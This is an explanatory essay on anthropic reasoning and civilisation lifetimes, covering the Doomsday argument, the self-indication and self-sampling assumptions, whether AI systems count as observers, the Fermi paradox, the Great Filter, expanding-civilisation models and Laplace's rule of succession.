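Simpson uses a count of 100 billion births, give or take a factor of three. He concludes that humanity has a 13% chance of dying out this century, or roughly 0.2% a year, and that its median remaining lifetime is about 700 years. He argues that the self-indication assumption can't remove this result, because a given total number of observers could belong to a few large civilisations or to many small ones, and the many small ones would contain more people with a birth rank like ours.

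This works only if a universe with longer-lived civilisations has proportionately fewer of them. There is no obvious reason why it would, because the number of planets on which civilisations arise shouldn't depend on how long they last. If the number of civilisations is the same either way, longer lifetimes mean more observers in total, and the self-indication assumption cancels the penalty as before.

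### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal proposes a method, full non-indexical conditioning, that doesn't use reference classes. It counts everything you remember as evidence, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but only as evidence that someone with these memories exists, leaving out the indexical fact that you are that person.

He illustrates it with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, each number being equally likely, and you are one of them. Each subject tosses a coin three times alone in a room, and you get heads, tails, tails. Every subject gets some sequence, so it is odd that yours should affect your estimate of how many subjects there are. But it would if you reasoned that someone is more likely to get this sequence when there are more subjects. That reasoning would make 20 subjects about seven times as probable as one.

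The oddity disappears if you include all your other characteristics, such as your age, hair colour and taste in music. The chance that any one subject matches this description is a tiny number $\epsilon$, so the chance that one of $n$ subjects does is almost exactly $n\epsilon$. Twenty subjects are then 20 times as probable as one, however the coin landed. You would get the same answer by reasoning that a larger experiment was more likely to recruit you.

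Your birth rank is also among your memories. If $N$ humans will ever live and your rank is $r$, then

$$P(\text{someone with your memories exists} \mid N) = \begin{cases} \epsilon & N \geq r \\ 0 & N < r \end{cases}$$

Your birth rank therefore rules out only totals we have already passed. In Bostrom's example, the probability that humanity will have only 200 billion members stays at 5% instead of rising to 98%.

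In a universe of moderate size, Neal's method gives the same answers as using the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions together. Self-indication multiplies a hypothesis's probability by $|C|$ and self-sampling multiplies it by $|D|/|C|$, so the size of the reference class, $|C|$, cancels. It therefore faces the Presumptuous Philosopher problem too. Neal's method requires a universe small enough that nobody else is likely to have your exact memories. Neal estimates that there are at least $10^{30{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible sets of human memories, so the observable universe is easily small enough. An infinite universe like the one Knobe and colleagues describe is not, because somebody there has your memories whichever theory is true.

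Simpson objects to using your exact memories as evidence at all. He compares them to a set of six numbers that someone has picked from the UK National Lottery's past results to show you. Any given set is more likely to have come up if there have been many draws, but the person could have found a set to show you after a single draw, so seeing this one gives you no reason to expect that there were many. Simpson thinks the same applies to your memories and DNA, because anyone who existed in your place would have found their own details just as improbable. His comparison assumes that someone else's existence would have been equally good evidence, which is close to what supporters of the self-indication assumption deny.

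### Existence times selection

Brewer and colleagues add the step that Simpson's lottery example suggests is missing. In their method, Alice's evidence is that she exists and that she is the person selected from her reference class:

$$P(\text{exists and selected}) = P(\text{exists}) \times P(\text{selected} \mid \text{exists})$$

If there have been $N$ lottery draws, the chance that a particular set has come up is about $N\epsilon$, and the chance that it is the one you see is $1/N$. The product is $\epsilon$, so seeing that set is no evidence of how many draws there have been.

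They call this full indexical conditioning. Neal had suggested the name in 2006 but rejected the idea because it seemed to give everyone a mystical "essence" in addition to their memories. Brewer and colleagues think it requires no such essence. They imagine a professor writing a program that draws conclusions from its user's memories. The professor can't predict which of the universe's $N$ observers is using the program, so each has a probability of $1/N$ of being the user.

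Alice, in her cell, is comparing the populations of Wales and the USA. Each Welsh person has a tiny probability $\epsilon$ of matching her in every detail, so she exists with probability $N_{\text{Wales}}\,\epsilon$. If her class consists of everyone in the two countries, then

$$P(\text{exists and selected}) = N_{\text{Wales}}\,\epsilon \times \frac{1}{N_{\text{Wales}} + N_{\text{USA}}} \propto \frac{N_{\text{Wales}}}{N_{\text{Wales}} + N_{\text{USA}}}$$

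The likelihood is therefore proportional to the Welsh share of the combined population. This likelihood raised her probability that Wales is the larger country from 1/2 to 3/4. She learns nothing from her birth about the size of the combined population, unless she already thought it was related to the Welsh share.

Now suppose she widens her class to everyone in the United Kingdom and North America. The denominator becomes $N_{\text{UK}} + N_{\text{NA}}$, which seems to change the result. Brewer and colleagues reply that the new fraction is a product of two others. Using rounded populations of 3 million for Wales, 340 million for the USA and 670 million for the wider class,

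$$\frac{3}{670} = \frac{343}{670} \times \frac{3}{343}$$

The last fraction is the Welsh share of Wales and the USA, as before. The other is the share of the wider class that lives in those two countries. If Alice's beliefs about the two fractions are independent, she can treat them separately and reach the same conclusion about Wales and the USA as she did with the smaller class.

The reference class must include everyone the question is about. Suppose Alice, who is Welsh, wants to know what share of the UK's population is Welsh but puts only herself in the class. She is then certain to be the person selected, so the calculation no longer divides by the size of the population. This is Neal's method, and under it her existence favours a larger Welsh population.

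For the Doomsday argument, Alice's exact description includes her birth rank $k$. The probability that she exists is $\epsilon$ if at least $k$ humans are ever born, as in Neal's method, and the probability that she is selected is $1/N$:

$$P(\text{exists and selected}) = \frac{\epsilon}{N} \qquad (N \geq k)$$

This is the likelihood that Leslie and Bostrom used. Brewer and colleagues accept it even in cases that Neal considers absurd. Suppose an asteroid is about to kill everyone, and you are alone on South Georgia, an island on the opposite side of the Earth from the impact. You will probably be the last human to die, and the likelihood implies that you should begin to doubt that many people lived before you. Brewer and colleagues agree that you should reason this way, but say you would have so much evidence about the past that a factor of $1/N$ would hardly matter.

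### What this leaves to the prior

Brewer and colleagues argue informally that the choice of reference class doesn't affect "substantive conclusions, provided the reference class is large enough for the question being asked". They leave a full theory for later work. Their own example of *Homo sapiens* and the genus *Homo* shows that the claim is true only under a condition.

Let $N_S$ be the number of *Homo sapiens* who will ever live and $N_H$ the number for the whole genus. If Alice's class is her species, her likelihood is proportional to $1/N_S$. If it is the genus, the likelihood is

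$$\frac{1}{N_H} = \frac{N_S}{N_H} \times \frac{1}{N_S}$$

She can ignore the extra fraction, our species' share of the genus, only if it is independent of $N_S$. If it were, learning that our species has a long future would not change her estimate of that share. This is hardly possible, because the other known species are extinct and their numbers are fixed, so the longer our species lasts, the larger its share becomes.

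If a wider class has a fixed number $M$ of other members, the likelihood is proportional to $1/(N_S + M)$. In Bostrom's example, with a 5% prior for 200 billion humans and 95% for 200 trillion, the class makes a large difference:

| Other members of the class | Chance that humans total only 200 billion |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 240 billion | 96% |
| 10 trillion | 52% |
| 1,000 trillion | 6% |

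All these classes are large enough for the question of how many humans there will be, and every row uses the same prior for that number. If there are enough other members, the Doomsday effect almost vanishes, as it did when we added enough civilisations whose fates were independent of ours.

Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that the extra fraction matters if the question is about *Homo sapiens*, and that such unknowns need their own priors. They also note that wider classes have larger birth ranks, which lead to more optimistic forecasts for those classes. Their method is an improvement because it moves much of the problem into the prior, where we can use evidence to discuss whether the number of other observers would grow along with our own. Evidence can't settle where to draw a line around "humans". But if the number of other observers is fixed, we still have to decide, without help from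 their method, whether Alice is a random human or a random member of something larger.

### Your place in the world

Lacki thinks the factor of $1/N$ is wrong when we apply it to ourselves. His paper is named after a parable in which a teacher learns from Copernicus that we are not at the centre of things, and concludes that we are probably not at the midpoint of human history. About 109 billion people have been born, so the teacher is 95% confident that the number still to be born is not between roughly 99 and 120 billion. There could be trillions more, or none. This is as valid as Gott's 95% interval, which leaves out the two ends of history instead of the middle. Lacki uses the parable to show that the Doomsday argument gets its force from the $1/N$, not from the idea that the beginning or end of history is special.

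His alternative separates what a theory predicts about the world from where you are in that world. He explains it with a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters either wake you on Monday only, or wake you on Monday and again on Tuesday after erasing your memory of Monday. You have no idea which plan they chose, so you give each a probability of 1/2. You wake up, and they tell you it is Monday.

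Under the self-sampling assumption, learning that it is Monday has a likelihood of 1 on the short plan and 1/2 on the long one, so the probability of the short plan rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Lacki says it should stay at 1/2. You wake on Monday under both plans, so learning the day gives you no evidence about which plan is in use. If the long plan instead woke you on only one of the two days, chosen in some unknown way, you might have slept through Monday. Waking on Monday would then be evidence against the long plan, and 2/3 would be correct.

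He applies the same reasoning to humanity. Someone with your memories could only have been born around this point in history, and would exist whether history turns out short or long. You can therefore infer from your birth rank where you are in history, but not how many people will follow.

An alien visitor might learn more if she set out to find the nearest living civilisation, however far away, and arrived at a random moment in its existence. A long history has more moments at which she could arrive, so finding the civilisation young would be evidence that its history will be short. If she instead visited one particular planet at a random time, she could miss the civilisation, and would be less likely to miss a long-lived one. This cancels the effect, as in Caves's criticism of Gott.

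To make this work in general, Lacki gives each theory a set of weights for where you might be and adjusts them as you learn more. He points out several unsolved problems. Suppose the short plan is to wake you on either Monday or Tuesday, with equal probability, and the long plan is to wake you on both. If the experimenters tell you it is Monday, his method raises the probability of the long plan to 2/3. It does the same if they tell you it is Tuesday, so you could have predicted the increase beforehand. He also admits that his only clear justification for one of his rules about sharing weights among hypotheses is that it gives the "right" answers. His objection to the Doomsday argument is easier to accept than the system he proposes instead.

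### AI systems as observers

If AI systems belong in the reference class, they could easily make up most of it. The number of AI observers depends on whether we count each model, each running copy or each conversation. Suppose, for illustration, that each conversation counts as one observer and that there are a billion conversations a day. AI observers would then outnumber all the humans ever born in less than four months.

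Brewer and colleagues don't require members of the reference class to be conscious. In their view, we could study one rock and draw conclusions about rocks in general, and we can reason about life in the universe without knowing whether large language models are conscious. A language model that could describe its own circumstances might be able to use the professor's program as well as Alice could. But if we ask which kinds of being are conscious, then under their method your being human is weak evidence that humans make up a large proportion of conscious beings.

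Lacki uses fish to show what is wrong with such evidence. Suppose fish outnumber humans by 100 to 1. If fish are conscious, a random conscious being has a 1 in 101 chance of being human, so someone who began with even odds would, on considering that they are human, become about 99% sure that fish are not conscious. But there are eight billion conscious humans whether or not fish are conscious. If he is right, your being human is also no evidence about whether AI systems are conscious.

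For someone who accepts the self-sampling assumption, the effect on human forecasts depends on whether AI observers would replace humans or exist regardless of what happens to us. Take three futures that begin with equal probability. Humanity might end after 200 billion people and leave no successors. It might end at the same point, with AI systems taking its place and bringing the total number of observers to 200 trillion. Or 200 trillion humans might live, with no AI observers. Your birth rank then changes the probabilities as follows:

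| Future | If AI systems count | If only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity ends early, no successors | 99.8% | 50% |
| Humanity ends early, AI systems replace it | 0.1% | 50% |
| Humanity lasts | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The forecast for humans is almost equally bleak in both columns, but the columns differ on what comes after humans. Counting AI systems as observers makes a future full of them very improbable, for the same reason that the Doomsday argument makes a colonised Galaxy improbable. This result is a poor reason to stop worrying about AI systems replacing us, because it follows from the sampling assumption and uses no evidence about AI.

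If large numbers of AI observers will exist whatever happens to humanity, counting them makes the human forecast more optimistic. They play the same role as the other members of the wider class in the *Homo sapiens* example. With 10 trillion AI observers, the chance that there will be only 200 billion humans falls from 98% to 52%.

The boundary between humans and machines may also be unclear. Neal imagines our descendants colonising the Galaxy only after implanting computers in their brains. If these descendants no longer count as human, the class of humans could end soon without anyone dying early, and the Doomsday argument wouldn't count against colonisation.

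Neal proposes a test to help decide who belongs in the class: two observers who share all their information and reason well should reach the same conclusion. The test applies to observers of any two types, including people and AI systems. Suppose there are 1,000 people and either 10 or 1,000 AI systems, with both numbers equally likely. Each AI system advises a different person, and you have an adviser. If you count only people, you were certain to have an adviser if there are 1,000 AI systems but had a 1% chance if there are 10, so you favour the larger number by 100 to 1. Your adviser, counting only AI systems, was certain to have someone to advise in either case, so it stays at even odds and disagrees with you.

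You and your adviser have the same information but disagree. If you both use a class that contains people and AI systems, you both favour the larger number by about 50 to 1. Anyone who relies on the self-sampling assumption therefore has a reason to include AI systems that can reason about the same question, whether or not they are conscious. With Neal's own method, you would both get 100 to 1 without deciding who belongs in the class.

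## What the silent sky adds

Astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation, which is evidence about everyone else, whereas our age, birth rank and being first are facts about us. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The Galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of technology around each one should have produced many civilisations, yet we see none. Astronomers call this apparent conflict the Fermi paradox.

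In the Drake equation, the number of civilisations at any moment is the rate at which they appear multiplied by $L$, the average time they last. An empty sky limits this product but doesn't limit either factor alone, since civilisations could be scarce because they rarely appear or because they don't last long.

### The 5,000-year bound

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, turned the silence into an upper limit on $L$. They wrote the Drake equation as

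$$N = N_{EH}\, f\, \frac{L}{L_s}$$

Here $N_{EH}$ is the number of Earth-like habitable planets in the Galaxy, $f$ is the share of them that ever produce technology, and $L_s$ is how long a planet can support life, about 5 billion years. Each planet produces technology at most once, so $L/L_s$ is the fraction of its habitable period during which a civilisation is there to find.

If we are the only civilisation in the Galaxy, $N$ should be no more than about 1. With a million habitable planets, all of which produce technology,

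$$L \leq \frac{L_s}{N_{EH}\, f} = \frac{5 \times 10^9}{10^6 \times 1} = 5{,}000 \text{ years}$$

On these assumptions a new civilisation appears every 5,000 years on average. If each one lasted longer than that, their lifetimes would overlap and the Galaxy would usually contain more than one.

Rahvar and Rouhani consider anything from 100,000 to 10 million habitable planets plausible. Their formula gives very different limits across that range, and when fewer planets succeed:

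| Habitable planets | Share that produce technology | Upper limit on $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | All | 50,000 years |
| 1 million | All | 5,000 years |
| 10 million | All | 500 years |
| 1 million | One in 1,000 | 5 million years |

They stress that these figures serve as upper bounds, "not as predictions of actual lifespans". A sky with no visible civilisations is just as compatible with lifetimes of 200 years as with 4,000. Lifetimes of millions of years are also possible if technology is rare, and nobody has measured how rare it is.

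Under this formula, some common estimates also can't all be right. The figures Whitmire used imply a new civilisation every ten years, which would limit $L$ to ten years, but our own civilisation has already lasted ten times as long. Either civilisations appear much less often than Whitmire assumed or we fail to notice most of them.

### How much of the sky we have checked

A limit of $N = 1$ is stricter than the evidence requires, even if we would notice every civilisation that existed. If the Galaxy contains one other civilisation on average, there is still a 37% chance that it contains no others at a given moment. The average would have to be about three for that chance to fall to 5%, and using $N = 3$ as the limit would raise the limit on $L$ from 5,000 to 15,000 years.

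Rahvar and Rouhani accept that civilisations lasting between 5,000 and 100,000 years could coexist without finding one another. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy. If there were only one other civilisation, a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need about 200,000 years to reach it, but the nearest would take less time to reach if there were more. Their formulas together imply that if $L$ were about 77,000 years, about 15 civilisations would exist at once and would last just long enough to reach a neighbour.

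They also argue that any civilisation that broadcast signals in the past 100,000 years should be detectable now, which makes our failure to hear anything very informative. But this holds only if the signals are strong enough for us to detect. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, cite estimates that we could pick up radio leakage like our own from no more than about 60 light years away, in a Galaxy 100,000 light years across.

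They also give a formula for what we learn from searching a random sample of stars. If there are $N$ civilisations among the Galaxy's 300 billion stars, the chance of finding none in a sample of $K$ stars is

$$\left(1 - \frac{N}{3 \times 10^{11}}\right)^{K}$$

With $K = 1{,}000$, this chance stays above 5% until $N$ reaches about 900 million. A silent sample of 1,000 stars therefore can't rule out hundreds of millions of civilisations. A bound of 5,000 years needs much stronger evidence, such as the apparent absence of any civilisation that has spread through the Galaxy.

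### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson starts his argument in *The Great Filter* (1998) from the observation that life on Earth tends to fill every space it can reach. Most of our descendants might prefer to stay at home, but a few colonists would be enough. Within a million years they might be expanding at close to the speed of light and altering stars in ways that others could see. As far as we can tell, nobody has done this around any of the billion trillion stars whose past we can observe.

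At least one step between lifeless matter and such an expansion must therefore be extremely improbable. Hanson lists the steps as a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and expansion through space. The Great Filter is whatever stops nearly every planet from completing these steps.

If the filter is behind us, we were very lucky to get this far, and the silence is no reason to fear for our future. If it is ahead of us, many civilisations have reached our stage and almost none have gone further. What we see in the sky fixes the combined difficulty of all the steps, so the easier the past steps were, the harder the remaining ones must be. Suppose technological life arises once per galaxy. A billion trillion stars make up about ten billion galaxies, so about ten billion civilisations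 would have reached our stage, and none would have visibly expanded.

Hanson therefore thinks that finding life elsewhere would probably be bad news. If simple life had begun independently on Mars, that would mean life starts easily, and we would have to look for the filter later in the list. A radio message from another civilisation would be worse, especially if it came from nearby, because it would show that even technology is not very rare.

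Hanson suspected in 1998 that most of the filter was in biology. He counted about nine hard biological steps, plus the need to have the right kind of planet and to avoid destroying ourselves soon. If each of these eleven hurdles reduced the odds by a factor of 100, together they would reduce them by a factor of $10^{22}$, enough to explain an empty universe. Our chance of avoiding self-destruction would then be about 1%.

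Life appeared quickly on Earth, but that doesn't show that the early steps were easy. Any planet where someone asks how hard the steps were must have completed them all in time, however hard they were. Hanson illustrates this with someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. She will almost certainly fail, but in the rare cases where she succeeds, the last three locks take an average of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours. The 100-hour lock takes no longer than the 10-hour one, because she would have run out of time if it had. This is a problem for Rahvar and Rouhani, who partly justify setting $f$ to 1 by pointing out that life began soon after Earth became habitable.

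A filter ahead of us need not be fatal, since Hanson allows that travel between the stars may be much harder than it looks, in which case civilisations could survive for millions of years at home. The absence of colonists therefore limits the chance of expansion rather than $L$. But a disaster can be the filter only if it is extremely reliable. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the Fermi paradox would hardly be reduced if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, because the remaining 1% could still fill the Galaxy. A disaster also would not explain the silence if it left behind a visible, expanding successor, as an AI takeover might.

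### Why SIA puts the filter ahead

The self-indication assumption (SIA) removes the Doomsday argument by giving more weight to hypotheses on which more people like us exist. The philosopher Katja Grace noticed that it creates a different reason for pessimism once we take the silence into account. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, illustrated this with three possible worlds, each of which has three planets. Hanson describes her diagram in a blog post, *Very Bad News*. The filter comes before life in one world, before intelligence in another and before space colonisation in the last. Only one planet gets past an early filter to reach our stage, whereas all three reach it if the filter is late:

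| Where the filter is | Planets that reach our stage | Probability before SIA | Probability with SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before life | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| Before intelligence | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| Before space colonisation | 3 | 33% | 60% |

Hanson had accepted SIA partly because it blocks the Doomsday argument. After reading Grace, he wrote that he had drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity.

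The shift is far larger with realistic numbers. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, a post by Xu based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, divides the filter into the chance that a star produces a civilisation like ours and the chance that such a civilisation expands. Suppose we infer from the silence that the product of these chances is about one in ten billion, and that the first chance could be anywhere from one in ten billion to certainty, with each order of magnitude equally probable. The probability that more than a tenth of stars produce civilisations like ours is then 10%. SIA raises it to 90%, which would leave each of those civilisations with less than one chance in a billion of expanding. Xu notes that we would probably have seen neighbours if they were that common, so the shift must be somewhat smaller.

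The same reasoning applies to lifetimes. In the earlier example of a civilisation aged 100, SIA gave a 75% chance that the mean lifetime exceeds 10,000 years. That calculation assumed that we knew how often civilisations appear. Suppose instead that we are choosing between two theories that fit the silence equally well:

- A civilisation appears every 1,000 years and lasts 1,000 years.
- A civilisation appears every million years and lasts a million years.

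Both theories predict an average of one civilisation at a time. But under the theory of short lives, 1,000 times as many civilisations pass through their first century, so SIA favours it by 1,000 to 1. Treating ours as a random existing civilisation gives the same odds, because the share of civilisations younger than 100 years is also 1,000 times larger under that theory. The two rules disagree about lifetimes when the rate of appearance is known, but they agree here because the silence fixes the average number of civilisations that exist at once.

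Grace found a similar agreement in her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, although the self-sampling assumption gave different results in some cases. She explains in a summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, that the outcome depends on the reference class. If the class includes people who live after a future filter, a severe filter makes us more typical of the class, as in the Doomsday argument. If the class also includes earlier creatures, the self-sampling assumption favours easier steps between them and us. Neal's method also points to a later filter.

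Stuart Armstrong at first accepted Grace's argument but soon questioned it in *SIA won't doom you*. He imagined four equally probable worlds, two with early filters and two with late ones. One world of each type had twice as many civilisations like ours as the other. SIA gave the more populous world of each type twice the weight of the other, so the probability of a late filter stayed at one half. Grace replied that he had made one of his early-filter worlds larger to compensate. In worlds of the same size, a late filter still allows more civilisations to reach our stage. Her reply seems right, since we have no reason to expect larger worlds to have earlier filters.

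Armstrong's other objection is that life may need several billion years to get started anywhere, after which nothing stops it, and the Galaxy may now be full of civilisations at about our level. SIA also favours this scenario, although it has no filter. Armstrong admitted that the scenario is very improbable, because a great many planets would have to reach the same stage almost simultaneously. He still expected SIA to increase the chance of doom, but only slightly.

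### Uncertainty about the origin of life

Sandberg and colleagues argue that the Fermi paradox comes from treating guesses as measurements. They illustrate this with nine factors that multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each star. Suppose we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2. If we use the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations. The chance that it contains none is then about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. But if we draw each factor at random from its range and repeat this many times, 21% of the simulated galaxies are empty. This is because several factors are sometimes low together, a possibility we leave out when we use only the midpoints.

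Sandberg and colleagues argue that nobody knows the rate at which life arises from chemicals to within 200 orders of magnitude. They gave this rate a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, which is a generous assumption. For $L$, the time a civilisation remains detectable, they gave equal probability to each order of magnitude from 100 years to 10 billion years. The mean number of civilisations in the Galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. Before taking into account that we have detected no other civilisations, they put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the Galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

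They then updated these estimates on several kinds of silence:

| Evidence | Chance we are alone in the Galaxy | Median share of habitable planets with life | Median $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 52% | 0.64 | 1 million years |
| No civilisation at 1,000 stars | 53% | 0.09 | 860,000 years |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 3 in a million | 450,000 years |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | $4 \times 10^{-19}$ | 900,000 years |
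| Nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | $3 \times 10^{-38}$ | 1 million years |

The silence reduces the median for life's origin by a factor of between 7 and $10^{37}$, but reduces the median for $L$ by at most a little more than a factor of two. Learning that a product is small mainly lowers the estimate of whichever factor could most easily have been tiny. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon die out.

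Part of this result comes from how they modelled settlement. Their formula for the last row depends on $N/L$, the rate at which civilisations appear, and treats a civilisation that lasts 100 years as just as able to settle the Galaxy as one that lasts a billion. It therefore can't test whether civilisations die before they have time to settle anywhere. The results of searches for nearby civilisations do depend on $L$, but they also lower the estimate of $L$ only slightly. The median of a million years is the middle of the range that Sandberg and colleagues started with, so it isn't evidence of how long civilisations last.

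Their conclusion could also change if biologists learned more. They say it holds as long as most of the uncertainty is in the steps we have already passed, and that it could fail if that uncertainty fell below seven orders of magnitude. Finding a second, independent origin of life in the Solar System could reduce it that much, which is why Hanson was interested in Mars.

Sandberg and colleagues didn't use SIA, and their argument doesn't answer Grace's. If life arises on only one planet in $10^{38}$, hardly anyone like us exists, and SIA gives that possibility almost no weight. Their broad uncertainty about life's origin is a reason against pessimism only if we reject SIA, or if the universe is so large that people like us exist in any case. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* (2020) counts observers to argue that life probably spreads between stars. Life could then be widespread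 even if it rarely began, so its origin could no longer be the filter, and a later filter would be more probable.

### Civilisations that expand

An empty sky may also mean that we are looking just before it fills up. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) divide civilisations into loud ones, which expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they control, and quiet ones, which fail to do at least one of these things.

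They start from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared very early. If technology requires $n$ hard steps, the chance that a planet completes them all within time $T$ is proportional to $T^n$. This formula is behind Hanson's locks, and researchers have used it since 1953 to explain how cancer risk rises with age as cells accumulate mutations. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years. Over 99% of advanced life should therefore appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

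Loud civilisations would explain why we appeared so early. Once they fill the universe, no one else can evolve in an empty region, so anyone who sees an empty sky must have appeared before then. Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe and that we would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. We don't see them because they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light. By the time their light reached us, they would nearly have arrived, and if they had arrived already, we would not have evolved here.

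This model depends on another assumption of typicality. Hanson and colleagues treat today's date as a random draw from the dates on which loud civilisations begin, even though our descendants may never become loud. They compare this to judging a strange planet's gravity from a feeling that you could jump 1.3 metres. The estimate may be good even if you never jump, but you would learn much less from the feeling if you had no idea whether you were a typical jumper. We are in that position because we have no other civilisation to compare ourselves with.

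Hanson and colleagues' estimates are gloomy for anyone who hopes that the Galaxy is full of quiet civilisations. Their model fixes how often loud civilisations appear, so quiet ones can be common only if very few of them ever become loud. Suppose quiet civilisations last a million years on average. For even one other to have existed at some time in our Galaxy, the chance of a quiet civilisation becoming loud must be below about one in 10,000. For one to be active now, that chance must be below about one in ten million. We would presumably face similar odds. The model doesn't help us to estimate $L$, because the million-year lifetime is an assumption, which they call generous.

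Under SIA, a theory loses support if expansion leaves too little room for people like us. In work from 2021 that Xu quotes, Jay Olson and Toby Ord imagine someone who finds two lectures equally persuasive, one implying that civilisations can expand at 10% of the speed of light and the other at 90%. Slower expansion would leave room for about 1,000 times as many civilisations at our stage, because the volume each one fills grows with the cube of its speed. Someone who accepted SIA would therefore be 99.9% sure of the lower speed without learning anything more about spacecraft.

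In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Cook tested how much such conclusions depend on the sampling rule. Under SIA, many expanding civilisations will almost certainly appear in the region of space that we could ever affect. Under the self-sampling assumption, with observers in civilisations like ours as the reference class, there is about an 85% chance that none will. The second result could reverse if planets around long-lived stars are habitable, because we would again need to explain why we arrived so early. Astronomers may be able to find out whether those planets are habitable, but that wouldn't settle which sampling rule to use.

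### Simulated observers

Xu's main objection is that Grace counts only people who evolved naturally. A civilisation that spread across many galaxies might run detailed simulations of earlier societies, and the people in them would have the same evidence as we do. If it simulated a trillion times as many people in our situation as a universe of short-lived civilisations would contain, SIA would favour the simulation scenario by a trillion to one. Under SIA, we should then expect that some civilisations do expand, and that we are probably living in a simulation run by one of them.

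Xu does not endorse SIA, and aims only to show that those who do can't stop at Grace's conclusion. Simulated people might be impossible to create or might not be conscious, but with odds of a trillion to one, even a one-in-a-million chance that conscious simulated people are possible would outweigh the alternative. Cook's model showed the same reversal. According to a comment on that work, apparently by Cook, SIA no longer raises the chance of doom once the model includes simulations of people like us.

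This reply doesn't make our own future look safe, because a simulation could stop at any time. But it does show that what SIA implies about the filter depends almost entirely on which hypothesis contains the most people like us. Anyone who thinks that is too weak a basis for accepting the simulation conclusion also has a reason to distrust the late-filter conclusion, since both come from the same rule.

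### Silent for part of the time

Hanson pointed out in 1998 that the Drake equation assumes a civilisation never returns after it disappears. Blanco and colleagues drop that assumption in their simulations. In each simulated year, a civilisation uses part of its resources and runs some risk of disaster. If its resources run out or disaster strikes, it collapses, stays dormant for decades and starts again with a fraction of its original resources.

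The scenario with the lowest share of active time, called "Living with the Land", shows how a civilisation can persist and still be silent for most of its history. It begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. After 100 dormant years it recovers a tenth of its original stock, which lasts only another 24 years. It recovers in this way six times in all within the 1,000 years, and is therefore active for

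$$240 + 6 \times 24 = 384 \text{ years}$$

This agrees with the 38% that Blanco and colleagues report from 200 runs with slightly varied numbers. If the pattern continued for much longer, the long first period would matter less and the active share would fall towards 24 years in every 124, or 19%. The civilisation would still exist, but an astronomer looking at a random moment would probably miss it.

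In most of the model's scenarios that led to collapse, the outcome depended mainly on how fast the civilisation used its resources and how much it regained afterwards. The main exception was a scenario with a high annual risk of disaster. These results show which assumptions affect the model most, but not how often real civilisations recover.

Blanco and colleagues suggest that such interruptions may help to explain the silence. The effect is modest. Two civilisations that are each active 38% of the time, in unrelated periods, are both active only 14% of the time, so interruptions can hide a particular civilisation. But if the Galaxy contained a million such civilisations, 380,000 of them would still be active now. Interruptions could hide them all only if each were active for about a millionth of its existence. Counting only active time would raise the limit of 5,000 years to about 13,000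 years.

Traces that outlast a collapse make the silence harder to explain. Blanco and colleagues note that the refrigerant gas CFC-12 lasts about 140 years in the atmosphere, longer than the dormant periods in any of their scenarios. Another industrial gas, carbon tetrafluoride, lasts about 50,000 years, and satellites in high orbits may last for tens of thousands. A planet with such traces could look inhabited while its civilisation was dormant and long after its final collapse. The telescopes that might detect these gases on other planets are still being planned, so we can't yet treat the lack of detections as evidence that the gases are absent.

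## How much a few related cases can show

Nobody has found a second technological civilisation, so evidence about how long such civilisations last has to come from our own unfinished history, which is a single case, or from similar things on Earth that have ended, such as states and empires. Historians have dated hundreds of past states, but those states traded with, copied and conquered one another, so we can learn less from them than from the same number of independent cases.

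### One unfinished case

When statisticians know only that something has lasted longer than a certain time, they call its lifetime censored. Suppose an engineer switches on ten light bulbs and stops the test after 1,000 hours. Four bulbs burned out, after 200, 400, 600 and 800 hours, and six still work. If she averages only the four that failed, she gets 500 hours, which is far too short. If the risk of failure is constant, the best estimate of the mean lifetime is the total time that all ten bulbs were on, divided by the number of failures:

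$$\frac{2{,}000 + 6 \times 1{,}000}{4} = 2{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

Our technological civilisation is like a single bulb that still works after 100 years. With no failures to divide by, this method gives no estimate, but we can still ask how large the risk might be.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for this kind of problem in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened $s$ times in $n$ trials, and we began by thinking every value of its probability equally likely, the probability that it happens on the next trial is

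$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of an event from $s$ occurrences in $n$ trials by adding two imaginary trials, one with the event and one without, which gives $(s+1)/(n+2)$. Humanity has had nuclear weapons for the 81 years from 1945 to 2026, and no catastrophe has ended technological civilisation in that time. If each year counts as a trial, then $s = 0$ and $n = 81$, and the rule gives a probability of 1/83, or about 1.2%, for such a catastrophe in the next year.

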